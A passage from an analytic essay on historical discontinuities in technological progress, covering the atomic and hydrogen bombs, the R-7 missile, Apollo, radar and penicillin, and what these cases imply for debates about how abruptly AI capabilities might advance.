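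After YBCO, the record also rose faster, by 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the previous rate. Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace has not checked this pattern carefully, but it suggests that fast progress often continues after a jump.

### Indirect evidence for the argument

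The survey's best evidence that jumps came in neglected fields is that features of products jumped far more often than other measures. AI Impacts defines a feature as something desirable that is not the main purpose of most of the work, such as the size of a ship. It defines measures of performance as those close to what people were trying to achieve, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day.

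| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

These figures include jumps that were not robust. The difference between features and performance is what one would expect if direct effort smooths progress. Of the 22 product trends, 11 had a large jump, and all 11 were features. If the trends were independent and the kind of measure made no difference, the chance that all six performance trends would escape large jumps is

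C(11, 6) / C(22, 6) = 462 / 74,613 = about 0.6 percent,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

But the trends are not independent. Four measure the height of structures in different ways, with five to eight jumps each, and two measure the size of British warships in different ways, with 17 jumps between them. If all six count as product features, they supply at least half of the 73 jumps in that group. The warship jumps also disappear if one fits a hyperbola to the trend. The comparison therefore rests on far fewer separate histories than there are trends in the table, and many of them concern the size of large objects.

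Progress was smooth on several measures that competitors were trying to improve. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts found no jump that large in the energy of particle accelerators, which rival laboratories in several countries were trying to raise. It also found none in the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018, or in telecommunications performance (the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels) from 1840 to 2015.

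A smooth record in a fast field can still contain large steps. According to Korzekwa, telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fiber and every two years afterward. Ten years of progress therefore multiplied performance by about 3 in the earlier period and by 32 in the later one. In the later period, a new system could have been 20 times as good as the last without counting as even a moderate jump.

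Progress was less smooth on other measures that people competed over. Around 1930, the developers of three New York skyscrapers openly competed to build the tallest building in the world. The winner, the Empire State Building, came 19 years ahead of the trend for all structures. Rivals also competed for the land speed record, where the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year after jet-powered cars arrived. But the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the overall trend, so none counts as a jump by AI Impacts' usual method.

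The dates of the jumps give some weaker support. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happened by 1960, although the world has spent far more on research since then. If more effort produced more jumps, we would expect most of them to have come after 1960. However, jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so faster progress makes it harder for an advance to qualify. People may also be more likely to suggest famous older inventions.

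### Other explanations

Every one of the ten events has at least one plausible explanation besides neglect.

New physics played a part in the atomic bomb and perhaps in superconductors, which exceeded a limit that theory seemed to impose. Thresholds explain much of the Atlantic flight, the missile and the cables. The bomb also had a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Funding surged before the bomb and the missile, and the number of researchers surged before the superconductor YBCO. The remaining four events, from the pyramid to the bridge, came mostly from decisions to build on an unusual scale.

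None of these explanations is sufficient either. Grace notes that the eight trends most closely related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. Many technologies cross thresholds without anyone noticing, because the new method is still worse than the old one when it first becomes usable.

Ten cases are too few to separate so many overlapping causes. Seven of the ten jumps came in neglected fields if we count all the doubtful cases in favor of the argument, and only three did if we count them against it. Suppose that half of all fields are neglected and that neglect makes no difference. Chance alone would then produce seven or more about 17 percent of the time, and it would take nine out of ten to bring that figure below 5 percent. If 70 percent of fields are neglected, which seems at least as likely, we should expect seven out of ten even if neglect makes no difference.

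Coding all 38 trends for effort, including the smooth ones, would be a fairer test, but the sample would still overrepresent technologies that someone had suspected of jumping.

### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had earlier looked for jumps in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, tried to avoid that problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24 percent) had a big jump or a possible big jump.

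Sempere guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which lowers the rate to about 8 percent. This guess can be partly checked against eight of the technologies, which a commenter from AI Impacts said the organization had already investigated. Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three of the eight. If about three in seven of Sempere's twelve big jumps are real, about five of the 50 technologies had one, or 10 percent.

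These figures cover a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump at any given time is much smaller. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. Sempere left out printing, which had its jump before 1750. The 88-year average suggests a rate of about 1 percent a year, but only for the minority of technologies that ever jump. Across all technologies, the rate is closer to 0.1 percent a year.

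Sempere raised the estimated chance of a large, robust jump in AI at some point to about 30 percent, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been such a jump in 2020. Sempere admitted that this adjustment was not principled. Commenters objected that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend.

The sample provides a small test of the idea that narrow fields are more prone to jumps, and the results don't support it. Big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow fields, at 24 percent, while medium jumps were more common in broad fields, at 29 percent against 10 percent. But a broad field contains many technologies, and Sempere asked only whether it had ever had a jump, so broad fields had more chances to qualify. Their overall progress could still be smoother than that of narrow fields.

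Sempere did not record how many people were competing in each field, so the list cannot show whether neglect matters. Its big jumps include aviation, which began with a few enthusiasts, but also radar and spaceflight, on which rival governments spent heavily. Engineers went through several successively better versions of radar during World War II, but Sempere still counts it as a jump because massive state funding made progress so fast.

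One commenter considered the distinction between smooth and sudden progress almost useless for judging risk, because with enough archival work historians can usually find a few specialists who watched some number rise steadily. The commenter would instead ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups that had to respond. European shipbuilders saw their ships improve gradually, but for the Aztecs the change was sudden. This is a good objection to treating a smooth graph as reassuring.

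### Poor first versions

Korzekwa describes four patterns that seem to recur in major advances. The first version of a technology is nearly always of little practical use. Progress then speeds up. Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one, and experts disagree about which methods will work until somebody succeeds. Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and thinks there is a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. The examples come largely from technologies that people had suggested as examples of sudden jumps.

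Competition may be one reason that first versions are often poor. Theodore Maiman won the race to build the first laser in 1960 with a design that few of the researchers involved expected to work. His competitors were pursuing designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. Maiman's laser was too dim to produce a spot that could be photographed for publication. A team that insists on a useful product risks losing to one that builds the simplest thing that works, so races tend to produce weak versions early. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was likewise slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop flight across it ended in a crash landing.

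Christiano's argument relies on weak versions of a technology attracting investment early. These versions are the strongest link in this history between competition and gradual progress, though the link applies more to practical value than to technical records. For example, the first Atlantic cable and the first Atlantic flight were large technical jumps even though they were poor products.

The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. Its builders had extremely scarce materials and needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa thinks that without those constraints, building a test device first would probably have been easier, and that device would most likely have been useless as a weapon.

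## Why the atomic bomb jumped, and which of its causes could recur

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. The United States began a full-scale bomb program in 1942, with Britain and Canada as partners, and tested a bomb in July 1945. Germany never attempted a program of that size. The Soviet Union had a small program, helped by spies. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet program, mentions about 3,000 pages of new espionage material.

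Five causes might explain why the atomic bomb was a jump. There is a gap between chemical and nuclear energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, physicists saw the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, the project had few rivals, and a state suddenly invested heavily in it. We can test each cause by asking what would probably have happened without it.

### Nothing between chemical and nuclear energy

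Nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical reactions because they rearrange the nucleus, where much stronger forces act, rather than the electrons. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in a table that AI Impacts reproduces, stores 142. The weakest nuclear source in the table, the radioactive decay of tritium, releases about 584,000, and uranium releases about 80 million if all of it splits.

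Explosives makers could not move gradually from TNT to uranium because there were no explosives with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the energy of TNT. The gap was so large that even a very inefficient bomb could be a huge advance. Per kilogram of its total weight, the Nagasaki bomb released only about one four-thousandth of the energy in a kilogram of uranium.

However, a powerful source of energy does not guarantee a jump, because engineers may use it badly at first. AI Impacts gives the example of jet-powered cars, which at first beat piston-engined cars by only a little.

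Nuclear power stations are an even closer comparison, because they use the same source of energy as the bomb, yet they did not suddenly make electricity much cheaper. In the 2018 note *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano observes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major jump, and that war is unusually sensitive to how much energy fits into a given weight. Weight matters more for explosives that a bomber has to carry than for coal delivered to a power station by train.

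### Why no feeble bomb came first

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small piece of uranium, most of them escape through the surface. Physicists describe the balance with the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, one fission has led to

k^n

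fissions in the latest generation. If k is 0.999, almost nothing is left after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, there are about 22,000 fissions. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. In a bomb k is closer to 2, and 80 doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second, are enough to split about a kilogram of uranium.

AI Impacts argues that this threshold ruled out feeble nuclear weapons. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A country that enriched 2 kilograms a year would have had no bomb for 32 years, and then one as powerful as 15,000 tons of TNT.

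A commenter on the article objects that very small nuclear explosions are possible. Low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before much of it has reacted, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon equal to about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it still released roughly 400 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Another commenter replies that what matters is how much easier a weak bomb would have been to make. If it costs as much as a strong one, nobody will build it as a first step.

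Early in the war, the physicist Otto Frisch considered a bomb whose chain reaction relied on slow neutrons. The reaction would take several milliseconds, so the material would heat up and expand before much of it had split. Frisch concluded that such a bomb might explode like a heap of gunpowder and was not worth the trouble. Weak nuclear explosives were therefore physically possible, but they would have offered almost none of the benefit of a powerful bomb while still costing much of what it did.

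Korzekwa, in a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that an inferior first version would have been heavier, not weaker. The designers had to give up one type of plutonium bomb because it would have been too long for an aircraft. Suppose that they had built a test device anyway, and that it weighed 100 tons and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. It would have been useless as a weapon but still 200 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. At the old rate of progress, that improvement would have taken

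ln(200 / 2) / 0.00139 = about 3,300 years.

The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in 1952, used a device of this kind. It weighed about 80 tons and no aircraft could have carried it, but per kilogram it was more than 100,000 times as powerful as TNT.

Haste, secrecy and scarce material therefore help explain why the first atomic bombs were usable weapons, but the jump did not depend on those conditions. Korzekwa compares the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over other explosives. The first laser was not very useful, because building another one cost little and nobody needed the first to be practical. The Hiroshima bomb, by contrast, used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, by Korzekwa's estimate, and the United States dropped it without testing the design.

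### A fast reaction is not a jump in technology

In a January 2015 article, Grace distinguishes the sudden change in a single pile or bomb as it passes critical mass from the jump in explosives as a technology. People often confuse the speed of the chain reaction with the speed of progress in explosives.

Grace argues that the change in a single pile explains very little of the jump in explosives. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, though chemical ones, and they improved slowly for a thousand years. Less than seven years before the first test, physicists learned that concentrating fissile uranium mattered. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

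A month later, Grace gave critical mass a larger role, as the reason no weak atomic bombs came first. The two articles are compatible if the energy gap determined roughly how much more powerful explosives would become, and critical mass made the increase happen in one step.

The threshold can also matter without a sudden gain in output. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first pile to pass the critical mass. Its power doubled about every two minutes until Fermi shut it down at half a watt.

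In AI, the fast reaction would correspond to a single system improving abruptly during training or while modifying itself, and the jump in explosives to a new system far better than all earlier ones. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes Grace as saying that a sudden change in one system's training matters only if it makes the finished system discontinuously better than the previous one. That is reasonable for measuring technological progress, but a sudden change during training could still matter for safety if the system becomes hard to control before its developers have tested it.

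### Late discovery, few rivals and a rush of money

If physicists had discovered fission in 1910, governments would have had decades to think about it, and more of them might have had reactors and stocks of uranium by 1945. The first bomb would have surprised fewer people, but it would still have used nuclear energy and needed a critical mass. So the late discovery explains the lack of warning better than it explains the size of the jump. AI Impacts regards the timing of the discovery, just before the largest war in history, as a coincidence.

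More rivals would have changed the date of the first bomb, but not necessarily made it earlier. In models of patent races, more rivals bring the first success sooner because their chances of success add up. But a bomb needs a fixed amount of enriched uranium, so dividing the same output among rivals delays it. One country that enriches 20 kilograms a year has the 64 kilograms needed for a Hiroshima bomb after about three years. If ten countries each enrich 2 kilograms a year and share nothing, each takes 32 years. Real rivals would probably have increased total spending as well as dividing it, so the first bomb could have come sooner or later than it did.

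Other countries' first bombs provide a rough check. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Their budgets differed, but each first test had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT or more, so none of these countries went through a stage of weak bombs. The tests were not independent experiments, however, since all four countries knew that the American bomb had worked and the Soviet Union copied its design.

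Competition and spending also affect who develops a technology first. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano calls it "extremely non-coincidental" that the bomb came from the country that spent so much more than others on weapons. Ord (2022) says the bomb required a major political commitment, as well as obtaining uranium and separating its isotopes. A small group with the right idea could not have met these requirements alone.

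Without the surge of money, the bomb would have come later but been about as powerful. AI Impacts suggests that the lack of a smaller version may itself have attracted the money. It compares the bomb to a large bucket of toothpaste, which may be worth buying if the shop sells nothing smaller but is probably a bad deal if the shop also sells small tubes. A government that could have bought a modest nuclear weapon for a modest sum might have started with that.

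The war then made the United States willing to pay extra to get the bomb quickly. Using several methods at once to enrich uranium accounted for around half of the Manhattan Project's cost, and other countries' later programs were much cheaper. AI Impacts suggests that the bomb could have been very good value from the start, but that the United States may have kept paying to get it sooner until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons.

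If this explanation is right, explosive power per dollar followed a smooth trend partly because of wartime impatience, not because rivals had already found the small improvements. A slower program might have produced a bomb that was a jump on that measure too. Supporters of the argument from competition can cite the smooth trend, but this explanation would make it weaker evidence for their view. The evidence for the explanation is thin, and AI Impacts calls its own explanations speculative.

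Competition and funding probably had a large effect on when the bomb came and who had it, but a small effect on how far it exceeded TNT. The bomb is therefore poor evidence that neglect causes jumps or that competition would have prevented this one.

### How much the lead was worth

In the 2018 note, Christiano calls the arguments for a nuclear jump much stronger than those for any other technology, because of the energy gap and because engineers could not make the bombs much cheaper by making them weaker or less reliable. He concludes that the theory of gradual progress makes no strong prediction about nuclear weapons. This concession is fair, but it limits the theory to technologies without such a gap, and a forecaster may not know in advance which those are.

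Christiano's note also discusses the bomb's effect on the balance of power. He estimates that the bomb took about four years to build and another four to become substantially more cost-effective than conventional weapons. He thinks the four-year American lead was long enough to be decisive but doubts that a two-year lead would have been, and he asked readers who knew the history better to correct him.

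Several of them doubted that even four years was enough, because the United States had few bombs and had to deliver them with slow B-29 and B-36 bombers against a new generation of jet fighters. One commenter added that in 1949 the stockpile could not have stopped the Soviet army from invading Western Europe, and that much of the Soviet nuclear program was in secret locations. Declassified American figures put the stockpile at 13 bombs in mid-1947, 50 a year later and about 170 in 1949.

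Another commenter replied that the stockpile was small because the United States had chosen not to exploit its advantage. The commenter argued that with wartime production and control of the air, a few bombs on capitals and arms-making centers might have forced a surrender. This is possible, but it assumes that American leaders would have gone straight from one world war into another. The objections show at least that a country can be first to a technology without having enough of it to use.

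That difference may be smaller for AI. One of the skeptics noted that a country needs years to mass-produce bombs, while software is trivial to copy. But copies of a large model need computers to run on, so a developer's lead would still depend partly on its hardware.

### What would have to be true of AI

In AI, the counterpart of the energy gap would be an undiscovered method far more capable than existing ones, with no useful method in between. Grace wrote in 2015 that the nuclear gap had no obvious equivalent in AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later argued that there could be one, in a 2021 discussion published by Christiano and colleagues. He imagines an algorithm, unlike current approaches, that could reason about science as well as people do without much computing power. Bensinger doubts that the history of bridges and ships is much evidence of whether such an algorithm exists.

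Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that the history of technology, including computer science, does provide evidence. Thousands of contributors have explored a vast number of ideas, and very large leaps without weaker predecessors have been rare. He expects AI to accelerate its own development, but considers a huge leap in algorithms at the same time a "separate, additional miracle".

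In another 2021 discussion, between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked what in AI corresponds to the "totally new physics" of the bomb. Shah guessed that nothing does, and that AGI will be a scaled-up version of ordinary AI. Bensinger instead starts from humans, whose general intelligence let them master sciences their ancestors never practiced. *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* turns this argument into a parable about people debating future explosives before anyone knows nuclear weapons are possible. They can tell from the Sun that some far greater source of energy exists, just as we can tell from humans that general intelligence is possible.

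People could not tell from the Sun whether there were intermediate steps between gunpowder and fusion, and we cannot tell from the human brain whether useful intermediate kinds of AI exist. Physicists could calculate the energy of fission by comparing the masses of uranium and its fragments, but nobody has a similar way to calculate what an undiscovered algorithm could do.

Yudkowsky does propose an AI counterpart to the critical mass. In an exchange with Christiano that Christiano and colleagues published, he compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile whose multiplication factor rises from 0.999 to 1.001. An almost critical pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced little power. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it.

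Christiano expects a slower approach, in which AI at some point doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, rather than to stay nearly useless until it is vastly faster.

The mathematics of a pile allows for both views. Suppose that each improvement made by people leads AI to make k further improvements on average, and each of those leads to k more. As long as k is below 1, the total number of improvements, including the first, is

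1 / (1 − k).

This total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Someone who measured the total would see the threshold approaching, and Fermi's team used the same relationship to predict when its pile would become critical. But the warning lasts only as long as k takes to rise. A rise from 0.5 to 1 over five years would leave time to respond, but a single software change that caused the same rise in a day would leave almost none.

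In AI, the counterpart of late discovery would be a method that hardly anyone takes seriously until it is worth an enormous investment. Yudkowsky thinks this could happen inside a company, if its board sees an exciting result and spends heavily on scaling up a prototype whose predecessors had earned little. Christiano replies that developers usually build the first version of something somewhat before it would be a very big deal, and then improve it. The possibility of powerful AI is widely known, unlike that of an atomic bomb in 1938, but a particular method could still be secret.

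A developer would have few rivals only if it knew something that others could not quickly learn or copy. Yudkowsky cites DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as a case in which only one company knew how to combine the necessary ideas. A rush of money is the easiest of the five causes to repeat because it requires no new fact about nature. A state could in principle create it, along with secrecy and a lack of rivals. Christiano regards a case like the bomb, in which somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage, as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI. Such a project could get far ahead of everyone else, but to reproduce the bomb's jump it would also need to find a gap or threshold in AI, which money cannot create.

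## What other wartime and Cold War crash programs did to progress

The atomic bomb came from a crash program, in which a state raises spending on one technical goal very fast and accepts waste to save time. If concentrated money is enough to cause a jump, other crash programs should have caused jumps too. Several were as urgent as the Manhattan Project, and some had as much money, but they dealt with different physics. Comparing them with the bomb therefore helps separate the effect of money from the effect of what there was to discover.

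### The intercontinental missile

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. Grace estimates that it cut the shortest time for a weapon to travel from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. The distance is roughly 7,500 kilometers, so the average speed rose from just under 300 knots to about 10,000.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the jump at about 500 years. The speed of the first missiles is uncertain, but this makes little difference. The jump would be less than a century only if the R-7's horizontal speed was below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometers.

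The choice of trend matters more. The figures from AI Impacts fit a linear trend of about 18 knots a year. But the record for aircraft had risen from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945, or 3.8 percent a year. If that growth had continued, reaching 10,000 knots would have taken

ln(10,000 / 288) / 0.0384 = about 92 years,

and subtracting the 12 years that had passed leaves a jump of 80. On this exponential trend, the missile would drop off Grace's list of ten jumps of more than a century, though it would still be a very large step.

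Because a ballistic missile's range depends on its speed when its engines stop, one that crosses an ocean has to be very fast. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and the range is

R = v² / g,

where v is that speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. The shortest useful Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometers, so v must be about 5,050 meters per second. The horizontal part of that speed is about 3,570 meters per second, or 6,900 knots. An aircraft can cross the Atlantic slowly because its wings hold it up, but a slow ballistic missile falls into the sea.

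Anyone in 1945 who knew this formula and the speed of German rockets could have foreseen the jump. The V-2, which Germany fired at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, had a top speed of about 5,760 kilometers an hour, according to History Skills' *Silent death from above*. That is about 3,100 knots, more than ten times the speed of the best transatlantic aircraft of 1945. The formula gives the V-2 a range of about 260 kilometers. To fly ten times as far, a rocket would have to be √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If rockets became that fast, the time for a weapon to cross the Atlantic would fall from hours to minutes. The date was harder to predict, because it depended on how quickly engineers could triple the speed.

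The R-7 came from a field that both superpowers were funding. According to the chronology on RussianSpaceWeb, the American company Consolidated Vultee began work on a forerunner of the Atlas missile in April 1946, and the Soviet government launched a large missile program based on German technology the next month. The American effort lapsed for some years, but by the mid-1950s both states were spending heavily. An Atlas flew its full range in November 1958, about 15 months after the R-7 did. Without the Soviet program, the United States would probably have made much the same jump a little later.

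Both countries also built shorter-range missiles along the way. These were useful weapons in Europe and Asia, and each side improved them steadily, but none could cross the Atlantic, so they did not change the transatlantic record. Competition produced intermediate versions, as supporters of the argument from competition would expect, but the transatlantic record still jumped.

As a weapon, the R-7 was much less of an advance than its speed suggests. It took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch and entered service only in 1959, according to New Space Economy. If the order to fire came without warning, a bomber ready to take off could have reached New York first.

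### Rockets, from the V-2 to the Moon

The V-2 came from a more concentrated effort than the R-7, since no other country had a comparable program for large rockets. The German army became interested in rockets in the 1930s as a replacement for the Paris Gun, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) finds that a V-2 test in 1942 reached 85 kilometers, twice the gun's record and 120 years ahead of the trend. Another V-2 reached about 175 kilometers in 1944, a further jump of 11 years. Grace leaves the V-2 off the list of large, robust jumps. The case is doubtful because few people had tried to send anything that high, and the army wanted range rather than altitude.

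Rockets repeatedly broke the altitude record between 1946 and 1957, but never by a surprising margin. The next jump came from a tiny project in October 1957, when the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to shoot small metal pellets away from the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that within a day they were more than six hundred times as far away as any object launched earlier, which put them 35 years ahead of the trend. The two superpowers were spending vastly more on rockets at the time, but they wanted to deliver warheads and put satellites into orbit, not send objects around the Sun.

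The race to put people into space is better documented, because there were few flights and both governments recorded them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) counts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which reached 327 kilometers, as a 23-year jump over the trend for rocket-powered aircraft. A forecaster relying on the newest of these aircraft, the American X-15, would have expected faster progress and seen a jump of only five years.

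The United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo program. In December 1968, Apollo 8 carried three astronauts around the Moon, about 377,000 kilometers from Earth. That was about 276 times the previous record of 1,369 kilometers, set in 1966. Yet it was only five years ahead of the trend, because the record had quadrupled between 1964 and 1966. If the trend includes Gagarin's flight, Apollo 8 was 19 years ahead. Three or four flights are weak evidence for any trend, and AI Impacts does not count Apollo 8 as a robust jump.

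Apollo almost certainly brought the first trip to the Moon forward by many years, but it did not start a lasting rise in the record for how far people have traveled from Earth. Apollo 13 went slightly farther in 1970, and then nobody went farther for at least half a century. The government cut funding once it had achieved its goal, and no other buyer wanted what the program produced.

A crash program can also slow progress elsewhere. Nobody set a new record for human altitude between 1935 and 1951. Jeffrey Heninger, who compiled the altitude records for AI Impacts, guesses that World War II drew researchers into work that mattered more to the war.

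### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is the closest comparison with the atomic bomb, because many of the same people built it, in secret, for the same government. It uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), American scientists had thought of it before they finished the first atomic bomb, and reasoned that it could be a thousand times as powerful as the weapons they were then planning. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, a thousand times the 15,000 tons of the Hiroshima bomb.

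Much of the thousandfold gain in explosive power in under nine years came from making weapons bigger. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, points out that designers can make a nuclear weapon about as powerful as they like if they accept more weight. Explosive power per kilogram is therefore the better measure of whether there was a jump. The Nagasaki bomb had about 4,500 times as much explosive power per kilogram as TNT.

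Ordinary fission bombs had also improved since 1945. In November 1952, the United States tested one with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT, partly in case hydrogen bombs were not ready in time. It weighed about 4 tons, so it was about 125,000 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT. The 80-ton hydrogen device tested two weeks earlier was only slightly more powerful per kilogram.

The Castle Bravo device weighed under 11 tons and was about 1.4 million times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. Between the Nagasaki bomb and the large fission bomb of 1952, the growth rate had been about 46 percent a year, so this further gain was worth

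ln(1,400,000 / 125,000) / 0.46 = about 5 years.

Subtracting the roughly 15 months that had passed leaves a jump of about four years. A trend drawn through two weapons is crude, but the estimate would have to be far off for the jump to be even ten years. The jump is similar when measured by total explosive force. The 1952 device was about twenty times as powerful as the largest fission bomb, an increase that would have taken about seven years at the rate of progress since 1945.

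The answer changes completely if we use the trend for explosives over the thousand years before 1945, because at that rate the gain from the Nagasaki bomb to Castle Bravo would have taken about 4,100 years. The newer trend is fairer for a forecaster in 1950, who knew about nuclear weapons and could see them improving. But that trend was so steep that seven years of ordinary progress meant a weapon able to destroy a much larger city.

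The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955, three years after the first American test. The United States therefore had concentrated investment, secrecy and a substantial lead, yet the hydrogen bomb was not far above the recent trend. Its designers, unlike those of the atomic bomb, had to surpass earlier weapons that were already powerful.

### Radar and the wartime research office

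The Manhattan Project was one of many American research programs during the war. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran most of the others and began the work on fission. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022) reports that OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million two years later. By the time the agency closed, it had spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. That was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had been investing in research before.

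The money came from a single source, and ten states received 90 percent of it. But the office often paid for several rival approaches to the same problem.

Radar was the office's largest program. By April 1943, the office had spent $28 million on radar research and $19 million on fission. By 1945, the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar sets, while the entire Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion.

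The most important advance in radar came before most of this money was spent. Because microwaves have short wavelengths, radar sets that use them can be small enough for an aircraft and still pick out small targets. Before the war, though, nobody could generate microwaves with enough power. Two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, solved the problem in February 1940 with a device called the cavity magnetron. A British mission took one to the United States that autumn. In November, the new agency opened a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with about 20 scientists, and the laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people.

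This laboratory supported work on more than 100 radar systems, trained manufacturers' engineers, sent staff to the front and kept improving the components. There is no long record of radar performance from which to calculate a jump, but the sequence of events suggests that if the magnetron was a jump, a small team made it. The large program then turned it into working equipment much sooner than a peacetime industry would have. Britain, Germany and other countries were also developing radar, so there was competition throughout.

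### Penicillin

Penicillin is the clearest example of how a program can transform output without causing a jump in results. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold stopped bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford purified the active substance a decade later, but nobody could make enough of it. In 1942, American firms produced about 40 million units a month, enough to treat about 40 patients at roughly a million units each.

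The research office persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them and organized clinical trials. The companies paid for most of the early work themselves. Another agency, the War Production Board, later recruited about 20 firms and helped them get equipment and build plants. By June 1945, monthly output was nearly 650 billion units, enough for about 650,000 patients. The price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to under $1.

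Syphilis was one of penicillin's main uses, and AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for a jump there. The largest drop in the American syphilis death rate was only five years ahead of its trend. It came in about 1940, two years before the country had produced enough penicillin for ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938 and may explain part of the drop. Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, but the largest one-year change, in 1944, equaled only four years of earlier progress. That comparison is weak because the case figures start in 1941.

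One reason for the smooth record is that doctors already had drugs that worked. Treatment with arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. If so, the older drugs cured about

0.25 × 0.90 = 23 percent

of those who started treatment. Penicillin took about eight days, nearly everyone could finish it, and early reports gave success rates of around 85 percent. On this rough reckoning, the share of patients cured rose almost fourfold.

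Penicillin might have been a jump in syphilis treatment on the measure that matters most to a patient. AI Impacts tentatively judges that it was not a large one, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had been a similarly dramatic improvement only about thirty years before. Before Salvarsan, patients took mercury, often for years, and many died of the treatment. The figures on the full burden of treatment are not good enough to settle the question. Penicillin may have made a sharper difference to other infections for which doctors had no effective drug.

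The office also took an interest in making penicillin chemically instead of growing it in mold. Nine firms, two universities and a government laboratory took part, and some scientists promised results within months. The effort failed because the molecule was harder to make than they expected, they had too little penicillin to test, and the British and American teams did not share enough information. Chemists did not achieve a full synthesis until 1957. The wartime effort may have slowed production of the natural drug, because companies feared that a cheaper synthetic version would make their new plants worthless. Gross and Sampat add that the work later helped chemists develop improved penicillins.

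### Effects that came after the war

Wartime spending also seems to have changed how fast some fields progressed after the war. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) studied the research office's medical branch, which cost about as much as four hours of American military operations. They matched its contracts to the subject headings librarians use to index medical research, then compared publications from 1930 to 1970 in subjects with and without contracts.

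Subjects the program supported that were little developed before 1940, such as antibiotics and steroids, grew substantially during and after the war. Established subjects mostly continued on their earlier path and then tapered off. The drug classes the program had worked on also produced significantly more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s. The program's results during the war were mixed.

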